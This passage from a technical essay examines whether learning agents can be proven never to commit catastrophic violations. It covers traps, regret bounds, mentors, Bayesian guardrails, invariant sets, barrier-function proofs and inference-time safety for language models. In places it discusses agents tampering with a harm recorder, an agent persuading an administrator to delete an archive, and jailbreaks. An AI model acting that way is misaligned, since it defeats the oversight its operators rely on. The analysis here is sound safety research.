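The proof starts by supposing that the agent has tried some dangerous plan ten times and never tries it again. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which an eleventh attempt brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent falls far short of the best policy for as long as it doesn't make the attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in every computable world, so it must make the eleventh attempt, and by the same argument every later one. If each attempt causes the event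 with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail to cause it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 1,000 attempts, this is about 0.004%.

Under the *No Heaven Assumption*, the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment. Without this assumption, the agent might already expect nearly maximal reward forever, and it would then lose almost nothing by ignoring an imagined heaven. The assumption still allows maximal rewards infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the period the agent cares about. Three leading asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling (acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis), try everything even if the assumption fails.

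The theorem gives no timescale, so the destruction may come long after any real machine has worn out. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. A designer can avoid this result by building in the knowledge that deleting an archive never leads to lasting high reward, but the agent is then no longer asymptotically optimal.

An agent that weighs the likely loss from exploring against the likely gain can also escape. Cohen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable worlds. A familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. An unfamiliar one gives 0 at first but might give 1 from some unknown step onwards, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to this never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action once at the start and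 sticking with it if it gives a reward is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop exploring. It may then miss a permanently higher reward, but it also stops testing dangerous actions.

### Regret and the number of serious mistakes

Even without traps, a good bound on regret allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which the expected score of the agent's policy in episode $k$ falls short of the best possible. The regret after $T$ episodes is $\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T$, and good bounds on it typically grow like $\sqrt{T}$. An agent stays within such a bound if it makes the worst possible choice in every square-numbered episode and acts perfectly in all the others.

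Standard algorithms can behave like this. They add a margin of error of about $\sqrt{\log(T)/n}$ to the estimated value of an action tried $n$ times by step $T$. While an action goes unused, $n$ stays the same but $\log T$ keeps growing, so eventually even a bad action looks worth another try. Dann and colleagues replaced this margin with one of about $\sqrt{\log\log(n)/n}$, which doesn't grow while the action is unused.

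Something has to give, however. They prove that no algorithm can achieve both sublinear expected regret and a finite limit on the number of small mistakes in every two-armed bandit problem, the simplest kind of repeated choice between two options. An algorithm that permanently gives up on an option has some chance of having given up on the better one, and it then loses the same amount in every later episode. Their Uniform-PAC criterion, which limits mistakes of every size at once, therefore allows a failure probability $\delta$. If $N_\varepsilon$ is the total number of episodes with $\Delta_k > \varepsilon$, it requires

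$$P(\text{there is an } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))) \le \delta,$$

where the limit $F$ is a polynomial that also depends on the size of the problem.

The limits can be high even for a small problem. A problem might have ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps, with each step worth up to one point. For mistakes that lose more than one point, the algorithm UBEV then has a bound of about five million episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. That is nearly 14 years of work for the office agent, although this is a worst-case limit and the agent may learn much faster.

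A more basic problem is that a "mistake" here is a policy with a low expected score, not a violation. Suppose that $\Delta_k$ is exactly the probability of a violation in episode $k$. UBEV's bound grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it allows a risk of $1/\sqrt{k}$. These risks have an infinite sum, so if the episodes are independent, the violations never stop, and about 2,000 occur in the first million episodes. Uniform-PAC ensures that the number of serious mistakes is finite, but it doesn't on its own guarantee that violations eventually stop.

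Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that researchers have since extended Uniform-PAC from small tables of states to some linear models. It is still an open problem to prove guarantees for over-parameterized models, such as the large neural networks used in some agents, under conditions that can be checked from data.

### Borrowing safety from an adviser

The office agent gets no resets, and its world contains traps. Kosoy's solution is to let the agent *delegate*. At any step it can hand the choice to an adviser, whose action takes effect as if the agent had taken it. The adviser must be "$\varepsilon$-sane", which means that it never enters a trap and that in every state it has a probability of more than $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long term.

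The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's habits. It picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the same state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because a sane adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent lets the adviser act. The hypotheses let the agent generalize to states in which it hasn't seen the adviser act. Some risk remains because the agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, and it might drop the true one.

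Kosoy proves a regret bound for this agent that applies to a stated planning horizon, not only in the limit. For a discount factor $\gamma$, the horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. In the two-action example, where entering the trap forfeits all later reward, a regret of $r$ means that the chance of entering it within one horizon is at most about $2.7r$. This is much closer to a lifetime bound than what asymptotic optimality provides.

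But halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long, and the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be uninformative for horizons shorter than a trillion steps. At one step per episode, the office agent would take 2.7 million years to reach that horizon. The agent's settings also depend on $\gamma$, so a longer horizon requires a different agent.

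The requirement that the adviser be sane is also strict. An adviser who enters a trap once in a billion actions doesn't meet it, and neither does one who doesn't know how to stop a growing danger when every delay risks a permanent loss. In this form, the theorem can't cover an AI system meant to avert dangers that its human adviser couldn't handle.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) propose a similar agent, Mentee, for general environments instead of a finite list. It leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor with a probability that goes to zero. Its performance guarantee is again about the limit, where it does at least as well as the mentor. They prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes dangerous actions, because people in a complex environment may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are unfamiliar, and may not recognize the danger if an agent proposed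 them.

### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues make survival itself the objective. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, and let $\mu_t^m$ be the same probability if it takes the mentor's action. The chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, and the regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^m - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

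They require the expected value of $R_T$ and the fraction of steps on which the agent questions the mentor to both go to zero as $T$ grows.

In general this is impossible. Suppose requests to the office agent come in 100,000 equally common kinds. For each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other adds an average 2.5-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and learning which action is safe for one kind doesn't help with the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million episodes, it learns the safe action for at most 1% of the kinds and has to guess for the rest. It guesses wrong about 495,000 times, which gives it a 71% chance of catastrophe, although the mentor's chance is zero. In the paper's proof, the number of kinds grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of episodes, and the chance of catastrophe then approaches 100%.

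The positive result needs further assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The mentor's action for one input must also be nearly as safe for similar inputs. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but before taking an action it checks the earlier inputs for which the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough to the current input, it asks the mentor for help. The standard method keeps wrong choices rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do.

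How well this works depends on the number $n$ of dimensions that describe an input. The regret bound shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Without constants and logarithms, a million episodes give these figures:

| Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

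Real requests to an office agent would probably need far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that asking for help can work than as an estimate of how much help is enough.

This guarantee is not a lifetime bound for an endless run, because the algorithm needs to know $T$ in advance and its regret is measured only against the mentor. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each episode, the mentor's risk over a million episodes is about 63%, and an agent with zero regret has the same risk.

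The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible moves and no resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can, under standard learning assumptions, with both its regret and the number of questions it asks growing more slowly than time. If a trap reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount at every later step, falling into it early makes regret grow in proportion to time. Sublinear regret therefore requires the probability of an early fall to approach zero as the time horizon grows.

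*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. Any algorithm that never abstains in the first round can suffer infinite expected regret. A cautious algorithm that tries things only near familiar inputs achieves sublinear regret if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but no algorithm can achieve it if every input is far from anything familiar. The approach also requires abstaining to be safe. The office agent can usually leave an invoice for tomorrow, but a vehicle in traffic may have no harmless way to do nothing.

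### A bound on the harm from each decision

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead propose a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a *posterior* probability, which is its initial (*prior*) probability updated on the data.

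The first result is for *i.i.d.* data, meaning independent observations from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, so its choice is cautious but still plausible. With probability one, there is a number $N$ such that after $N$ observations the true probability of harm never exceeds this theory's prediction. As with BoMAI's $i_0$, the theorem doesn't give the value of $N$. An agent's data are also rarely i.i.d., because its actions usually change what it observes next.

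For dependent data the result is stronger in one respect. By Ville's inequality again, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail always keeps the true theory. The highest harm prediction among the theories it keeps is then a valid upper limit from the first decision onwards, with no unknown waiting time.

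Both results need a finite or countably infinite set of theories, and the true theory must be in it with a prior probability above zero. The i.i.d. result also needs the theories to be distinct. Even under these conditions, the second result can require an $\alpha$ so small that a very improbable theory can block an action. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 1%, then $\alpha$ must be below one in 100,000. Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability, so a designer can't be sure that $\alpha$ is small enough.

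Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a small $\alpha$ rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. A large $\alpha$ allowed most actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions, so the theoretical guarantee gave no clear practical advantage in this game.

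The paper also discusses a version of BoMAI's memory-cell problem. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system *records* harm. The two agree until the recording fails, so no amount of data from a working recorder can distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories on its list until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can therefore block even the first attempt.

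These limits apply to one decision at a time. In the same game, a guardrail that knew the true probabilities and blocked every action with more than a 10% risk still allowed many explosions. If every permitted action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

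## What it takes to prove that an agent never violates

If a guardrail permits a 10% risk at every decision, a disaster is likely to follow soon. A never-violate guarantee requires the risk to be exactly zero at every step of an endless run. Whether this is possible depends on which states the agent can reach, not on how likely it is to reach them.

### Sure and almost-sure safety

An agent is *surely* safe if no possible trajectory contains a violation, and *almost surely* safe if the trajectories that contain one have a total probability of zero. Sure safety implies almost-sure safety, but for many requirements the reverse is not true. For example, an endless series of coin flips almost surely includes a tail, but not surely, because every flip could land heads.

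*Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) studies strategies that must meet one requirement surely and another almost surely. In one example, an agent must surely return to a goal infinitely often and almost surely eventually stop visiting certain other states. It needs unlimited memory to do both.

For a never-violate guarantee in a system with finitely many states, the distinction disappears. Suppose that the current state determines the probability of each next state. If a violation is reachable, a finite path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ leads to it from the start, and each step on the path has a positive probability. The probability of following the whole path is

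$$P(s_0 \to s_1)\,P(s_1 \to s_2)\cdots P(s_{n-1} \to s_n).$$

A violation always happens after finitely many steps, so the probability of any possible path to one is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is therefore positive. "Never, with probability one" thus means that no violation is reachable. The all-heads sequence has probability zero only because it is infinitely long, which lets the product shrink to zero.

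The risk also has a lower bound. If there are $N$ states and the smallest positive transition probability is $p$, the shortest path to a violation has at most $N-1$ steps, so the lifetime risk is at least $p^{N-1}$. If a violation stays reachable from every state the agent can get to, each further stretch of $N-1$ steps carries at least that risk, so a violation eventually happens with probability one. Suppose the office agent wipes the archive only if five independent mishaps, each with a probability of one in 1,000, coincide in one episode. The first wipe would take 2.7 billion years on average, but a guarantee that the agent never wipes the archive would still be false.

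Language models make this problem worse. A language model usually gives every word in its vocabulary a positive probability and picks the next one at random, so every finite text has a positive probability, including the command that deletes the archive. Developers can exclude the least likely words at each step, but it is very hard to show that no harmful text remains possible. A guarantee that the agent never deletes the archive is more likely to come from outside the model, for example from a permission system that refuses the command.

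### Removing every dangerous action

An agent that chooses its actions needs a policy under which the probability of ever committing a violation is zero. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) describes an algorithm for learning such a policy. The algorithm gives each state-action pair a score of 0 or $-\infty$. A final score of $-\infty$ means that, after the agent takes that action in that state, a violation has a positive probability whatever the agent does next.

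All scores start at 0. An action's score drops to $-\infty$ if the action leads directly to damage or to a state where every available action already has a score of $-\infty$. Once the scores have settled, an agent that takes only actions with a score of 0 always ends up in a state where another such action is available. These states form an *invariant set*, which the system cannot leave while the agent acts this way, whatever random disturbances occur.

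An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of damage gets the same score as one that always causes damage. Almost any email might mislead someone, so an agent that sends email could be left with no option but to do nothing. This is one reason some designers use shields (filters on an agent's actions) that allow a little risk.

The algorithm also needs examples of damage to learn from, so the agent commits violations during training. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that such an algorithm can identify the unsafe pairs in a finite expected number of steps, but finds a trade-off between detection time and the agent's exposure to unsafe events.

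To stay safe while learning, an agent must know every possible next state before it takes an action. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) lets the agent get some of this knowledge from similar situations, much as a tightrope walker might learn on a practice rope. The method also assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $\tau$, a known number above zero. Without this assumption, the agent could never prove from data that a transition is impossible. If $\tau$ is 1%, the chance that 1,000 trials all miss a possible transition is at most about 0.004%. If $\tau$ is one in a million, that chance can be as high as 99.9%.

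### The Wu–Ong–Xue theorem

Temperatures and positions vary continuously, so a single trajectory can have probability zero from its first step and the product argument no longer works. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for such systems. The next state is $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, d_k)$, where $d_k$ is a random disturbance from a set $D$. A set $S$ of states is invariant if

$$f(x, d) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } d \in D.$$

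The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The safe set $X$ is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary.
- The function $f$ is continuous and stays the same at every step.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one fixed distribution on a compact set $D$.
- The distribution has *full support*, so there is a positive probability of a disturbance arbitrarily close to any given one in $D$.

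Then some state in $X$ has a positive probability of staying in $X$ forever if and only if $X$ contains a nonempty invariant set.

One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in an invariant set never leaves it. For the other, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Because $X$ is compact and $f$ is continuous, $V$ reaches a maximum $m$ at some state. At that state, $V$ equals the average of its values over the possible next states, with unsafe states counted as zero. An average of numbers that never exceed $m$ can equal $m$ only if almost all of them equal $m$. So from a state where $V = m$, the system almost surely moves to another such state, and then to another. It therefore stays safe forever with probability one, so $m = 1$.

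Full support rules out the remaining exceptions. If one disturbance could push the system out of this set of best states, all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, and together they would have positive probability, which would contradict the first part of the proof. So no disturbance can push the system out, and the guarantee holds surely rather than almost surely.

It follows that the best possible probability of staying safe forever is either 1 or 0. If the safe set contains no invariant set, violation is certain from every start. In that case, the assumptions also imply that there is some number of steps within which at least half of all runs fail, wherever they start, so at most a quarter stay safe for twice as long and at most an eighth for three times as long. The theorem doesn't give this number, which may be enormous.

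One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows how valuable an invariant set can be. A point moves inside a disc of radius 1, and at each step its distance $r$ from the centre becomes

$$r' = |0.5 + (0.4 + r^2)\,d|\; r,$$

where $d$ lies between $-1$ and 1 but is usually close to zero. In the worst case, $d = 1$, the distance is multiplied by $0.9 + r^2$. This factor is at most 1 when $r^2 \le 0.1$, so the inner disc with $r^2 \le 0.1$ is invariant. It covers only 10% of the safe area, but from most other places the point very probably falls into it within a few steps.

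Their method therefore has to allow for risk only until the point reaches the inner disc. For a start at distance 0.45, it certifies with 99.9% confidence a lifetime safety probability of at least $0.97^2$, or about 94%. An earlier method for finite horizons multiplies its guarantee by 0.97 at every step, so after 100 steps it guarantees less than 5%.

### Noise without a limit

Many engineering models use Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, state that under unbounded disturbances a system leaves its safe set in finite time with probability one. They therefore guarantee safety only for a chosen number of steps.

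Their statement is true when the noise is added to the state and the safe set is bounded, because every step then carries at least some fixed risk. It isn't true in the disc example, where the noise is multiplied by the distance from the centre, so a point exactly at the centre would stay there under any noise.

Even when violation is certain, the time until it happens depends heavily on the safety margin. Suppose that a controller returns a machine to its ideal temperature every second and that Gaussian noise then disturbs it. If the safe limits are six standard deviations away on either side, the first violation takes about 16 years on average. At eight standard deviations, it takes about 25 million years. Each machine's risk is small but constant from second to second, so both have zero probability of staying safe forever, although in practice the risk matters only for the first.

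### What a learning agent in an open world changes

An invariant set guarantees safety as long as $D$ includes every disturbance that can occur, even if the disturbances depend on one another or an adversary chooses them. The claim that violation is certain without an invariant set also needs the theorem's other assumptions, and a learning agent in an open world breaks most of them.

The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so $f$ changes too. A designer can fix this by counting the agent's memory as part of the state, but if the memory grows without limit, the safe set is no longer compact. Requests to the office agent are not independent draws, since customers react to its earlier replies and attackers reuse what worked. Software is not continuous, since one changed character in a file name can redirect a deletion from a temporary folder to the archive. Nobody can list everything that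 an open world might send to the agent, and this undermines the guarantee from an invariant set as well.

When the other assumptions fail, an agent may have a good chance of staying safe forever even if it has no invariant set of safe states. Suppose again that the risk in episode $k$ is $1/k^2$, independently of the other episodes. A violation is possible in every episode, so no set of safe states is invariant. Yet the probability of no violation from episode $n$ onwards is $(n-1)/n$, which is 99.9% for $n = 1{,}000$.

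The theorem's proof fails here because the state must include the episode number, which has no upper limit. The safety probability approaches 1 but has no maximum. The same is true of an agent that becomes steadily harder to mislead, as in the cosmic-ray argument.

### The barrier-function error

Experts can miss errors in proofs of safety with probability one. Engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. Without noise, an agent that starts inside the region stays there if the rate of change of $h$ is always at least $-h$. Then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-t}$, so $h$ may shrink but never reaches zero.

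*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; published 2021) extended this idea to systems with continuous random noise. According to one theorem in the paper, keeping the *expected* rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$ was enough to keep the system safe forever with probability one.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with an example that uses Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Let the safe region be all positions at or above zero, and let $h$ be the position. The expected rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is above $-h$ wherever $h$ is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. But a Brownian motion that starts at zero has a probability of one half of being below zero at any given later time.

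Starting further inside only delays the violation. Suppose the motion starts one unit above the boundary and its variance grows by one unit per second. It crosses the boundary within one second with probability 32%, within 100 seconds with probability 92%, and eventually with probability one. The condition limits the average movement, but the noise is just as strong near the boundary as elsewhere.

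The flaw in the proof was a gap in its induction. The proof divided time at the moments when $h$ crossed a chosen level, downwards and then upwards, and showed that a certain bound held from each crossing to the next. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely many times, so all the numbered crossings happen at the same moment and the induction never gets past it.

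Clark's paper had a second theorem, for *reciprocal* barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary of the safe region. Its proof used the same induction. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, but they proved the result another way. For any finite period and any probability $\delta > 0$, they found a level that the barrier function exceeds during that period with probability at most $\delta$. The function would have to exceed every level before the system could leave, so the probability of leaving during that period is at most $\delta$ for every $\delta > 0$, and is therefore zero.

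They also repaired the condition on $h$. Let $\mu$ be its expected rate of change and $\sigma$ the strength of its noise. The new condition is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The added term $\sigma^2/h$ grows without limit near the boundary, so if the noise doesn't fade there, the controller must push back with unlimited force.

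A push that grows without limit as the agent nears the boundary can still be too weak if it grows too slowly. With $\sigma = 1$ and $h$ the distance to the boundary, a push of $1/\sqrt{h}$ leaves a positive probability of reaching the boundary, while a push of $1/h$ reduces that probability to zero. At $h = 0.0001$, these pushes are 100 and 10,000. A real motor has a maximum force, so it can't satisfy the repaired condition under this kind of noise.

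The counterexample to the original theorem takes only a few lines. Clark's simulations of several agents avoiding collisions had seemed to support the theorem, and five later papers listed by So and colleagues used its guarantee. But a finite simulation is poor evidence for a claim about all time, especially if the noise is weak.

### A safety allowance as part of the state

Reinforcement learning usually limits the average cost of violations, which permits some very bad trajectories. Wachi and colleagues list three formulations that instead require a limit to hold with probability one. Two limit the cost at every step, and the third limits the total cost of an episode.

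Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn the limit on total cost into something that standard learning algorithms can handle. The agent starts with a safety allowance $z_0 = d$, and the state includes what is left of it. If an action has safety cost $l_t$ and the safety discount factor is $\gamma$, then

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma}.$$

The agent can therefore become more careful as its allowance runs down. If the allowance falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty. Any positive probability of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within its allowance with probability one.

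The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, and proving this is the difficult part. If every policy has some chance of overspending the allowance, none has a finite expected cost, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

In practice, a large finite penalty replaces the infinite one, so a small risk can be worth taking. If overspending carries a total penalty of 200, a one in 1,000 chance of it adds an average penalty of only 0.2, and the agent will accept that chance for any greater benefit. Raising the penalty doesn't always help. When Sootla and colleagues raised it from the usual 200 to 10,000 and 100,000 in a double-pendulum balancing task, extreme safety costs became more common, apparently because of numerical problems in training.

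The new method still did better than methods that limit only the average cost. Agents trained with those methods were cautious from some starting positions and reckless from others, and regularly exceeded the limit. On a simpler pendulum task, all the new method's test trajectories stayed within the allowance. On a harder task, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, a few trajectories exceeded it. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

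Discounting weakens this constraint just as it weakens a limit on expected cost. With a cost of 1 per violation, an allowance of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999 per episode, the office agent could behave perfectly for five days and then commit a violation in every episode forever. The discounted total would be

$$\sum_{t=5000}^{\infty} 0.999^t = 1{,}000 \times 0.999^{5000} \approx 6.7,$$

so the agent would satisfy the constraint with probability one. Sootla and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by not discounting safety costs. An allowance of 10 then permits at most ten such violations in the agent's whole life, provided that nobody refills it between episodes.

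### "Almost surely safe" language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same construction to language models. Each action is the choice of the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Another language model, trained to recognize harmful text, assigns safety costs to the response as it grows, and the allowance is 10 per response.

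The main theorem has the same form as the one for Sauté RL. If an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, that policy stays within the allowance with probability one. Ji and colleagues also prove that a designer can search for this policy using the language model's internal representation of the text, which takes less computation than working with the text itself.

The practical method, InferenceGuard, only approximates this policy. It samples several continuations from the original model, heavily penalizes any that exceed the allowance or seem likely to, and keeps the best ones. A small trained network predicts which unfinished responses will exceed the allowance. The method then extends the responses it kept and repeats the process. If none of the samples is safe, it tries to make the next ones more varied, but the theorem doesn't limit how many samples it may need.

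The measured safety rates reflect this gap. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, had a rate of 91.04%, exceeding the allowance on about 305 of the 3,400 test prompts. Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, reached 100%. This is a strong result, but a model with a one in 10,000 risk of exceeding the allowance on each response would still have a 71% chance of passing the same test. At 1,000 responses a day, that model would exceed the allowance about once every ten days.

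"Safe" here means only that a response's total cost is at most 10. The same cost model sets the limit and measures the result, so if it assigns too low a cost to a harmful response, the test can count that response as safe. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees extend to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training.

A simpler design would guarantee that no response ever exceeds the limit on this score. The system would check each finished response before sending it and send a fixed refusal instead if the total cost was above 10. This would work as long as the refusal itself always scored below the limit. The system would refuse more often, and the guarantee would still be only as good as the score.

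### The model, the specification and the hardware

A program that checks proofs could have found the gap in the barrier-function argument, but it can't determine whether a proof's assumptions are true of the world.

The first of these assumptions is the model of the world. Suppose the permission system blocks every command from the office agent that would delete the archive. The agent can still email an administrator, who might trust it and delete the archive by hand. If the model leaves out the administrator, a proof can wrongly certify a set of states as invariant. A proof may also depend on assumptions about measurement error. Clark's results for systems with noisy sensors, for example, assumed that the estimated state stays within a given distance of the true one.

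The specification can also be wrong. An agent proven never to delete the archive might still overwrite every file with blank pages, or encrypt the files and lose the key. The proof would remain valid even though the company had lost its records.

The hardware that enforces the rules can also fail. A disk fault can corrupt the list of permissions, and the cosmic-ray argument applies to the enforcing computer as much as to the agent. Once the model includes such faults, states that were unreachable become reachable with small probability, and a never-violate guarantee is usually no longer possible.

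What remains is a lifetime bound. If the proof is correct whenever its assumptions hold, then

$$P(\text{a violation ever occurs}) \le P(\text{an assumption ever fails}).$$

If the permission system has an independent one in ten million chance of failing in each episode, it has about a 3.6% chance of failing at least once in the office agent's first year.

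## How a small risk per episode adds up

A permission system that fails once in ten million episodes sounds very reliable, yet it has a 3.6% chance of failing in the office agent's first year. The calculation is short. If each episode carries the same risk $p$ of a violation, independently of the others, the agent gets through one episode without a violation with probability $1-p$, through two with probability $(1-p)^2$, and through $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one violation in $n$ episodes is therefore

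$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^n$ is very close to $e^{-np}$, so the chance of at least one violation depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of violations. That chance reaches one half when $np$ is about 0.69.

At a risk of one in 100,000 per episode, the office agent has an even chance of a violation within about 69 days and a 97% chance within a year. The average time to a violation is longer, at 100 days, because a few agents last a long time. About 5% get through 300 days without a violation. If the risk is constant, each of these agents still has an even chance of a violation within about the next 69 days.

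| Risk per episode | First day | First year | First ten years | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 17 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 97% | almost 100% | 69 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 3.6% | 31% | 19 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1,900 years |

Making an agent a hundred times safer per episode can leave its chance of completing a year without a violation almost unchanged. Cutting the risk per episode from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 reduces the expected number of violations in a year from 365 to fewer than four. That is a great improvement if the company can repair them, but if a single violation would destroy the archive, it is still very likely to be destroyed within the year.

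### Without independence

A cruder limit needs no assumption about how the episodes depend on one another. Every trajectory with a violation contributes at least one to the count of bad episodes, so the probability of any violation is at most the expected count:

$$P(\text{at least one violation in } n \text{ episodes}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

This is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. With equal risks it gives $np$.

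Dependence between episodes can make the chance of at least one violation much higher or lower. Over 100 independent episodes with a 1% risk in each, that chance is 63%. If the whole risk comes from a flaw that makes the agent violate in every episode or in none, the chance is 1%. If instead the agent's disk fills up exactly once in those 100 episodes, at a random point, and this loses a record, the chance is 100%. So when episodes may be dependent, the union bound is a safe upper limit, but the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ is not.

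For independent episodes, the simpler bound $np$ exceeds $1-(1-p)^n$ by at most $(np)^2/2$. When $np$ is 10%, the difference is at most half a percentage point, so the simpler bound is good enough for most purposes. Once $np$ reaches one, the bound gives no information, because no probability can exceed one.

Control engineers often use the inequality in reverse. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) explains that they replace a single limit on the risk over $N$ steps with a separate limit for each step. For example, to keep the total risk over 1,000 steps to at most 1%, they can allow each step a risk of one in 100,000. This works for any fixed $N$, but over an endless run, equal limits add up to a finite total only if each one is zero.

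### A limit at each time is not a limit over all time

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* presents a driving method whose safety guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. The method forecasts conditions such as traffic density, predicts how much room the car will have, and filters out actions that look risky. Over the next $n$ steps, the probability of coming too close to another vehicle is at most $\alpha + nq$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the forecast misses the true conditions and $q$ is the chance at each step that the method overestimates the room.

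For a longer period of $T$ steps, the paper cuts the time into blocks of $n$ steps and adds their limits:

$$P(\text{a violation by step } T) \le \left\lceil \frac{T}{n} \right\rceil (\alpha + nq).$$

With blocks of ten steps, $\alpha = 1\%$ and $q = 0.1\%$, each block has a risk limit of 2%. After 50 blocks, or 500 steps, the total limit is 100%. The guarantee for the next ten steps is as good at step 500 as it was at the start, but there is no longer any guarantee for the whole drive.

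In simulation, on a merging road where conditions changed often, the method cut the collision rate from 17.52% to 0.21%. If each trip independently had a 0.21% risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 trips would still be 88%.

Statisticians meet the same problem when they check results repeatedly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes researchers who look at an evaluation after 100, 500 and 1,000 trials and decide each time whether to stop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recalculated it after every trial, forever, would almost surely come across an interval that missed the true value. For an interval $C_n$ meant to contain a value $\theta$, the two possible guarantees are

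$$P(\theta \in C_n) \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ for every } n, \qquad P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Only the time-uniform one on the right stays valid for a person who keeps checking. The paper obtains it by making the permitted error shrink fast enough with $n$ that the errors have a finite sum.

### The unit of exposure

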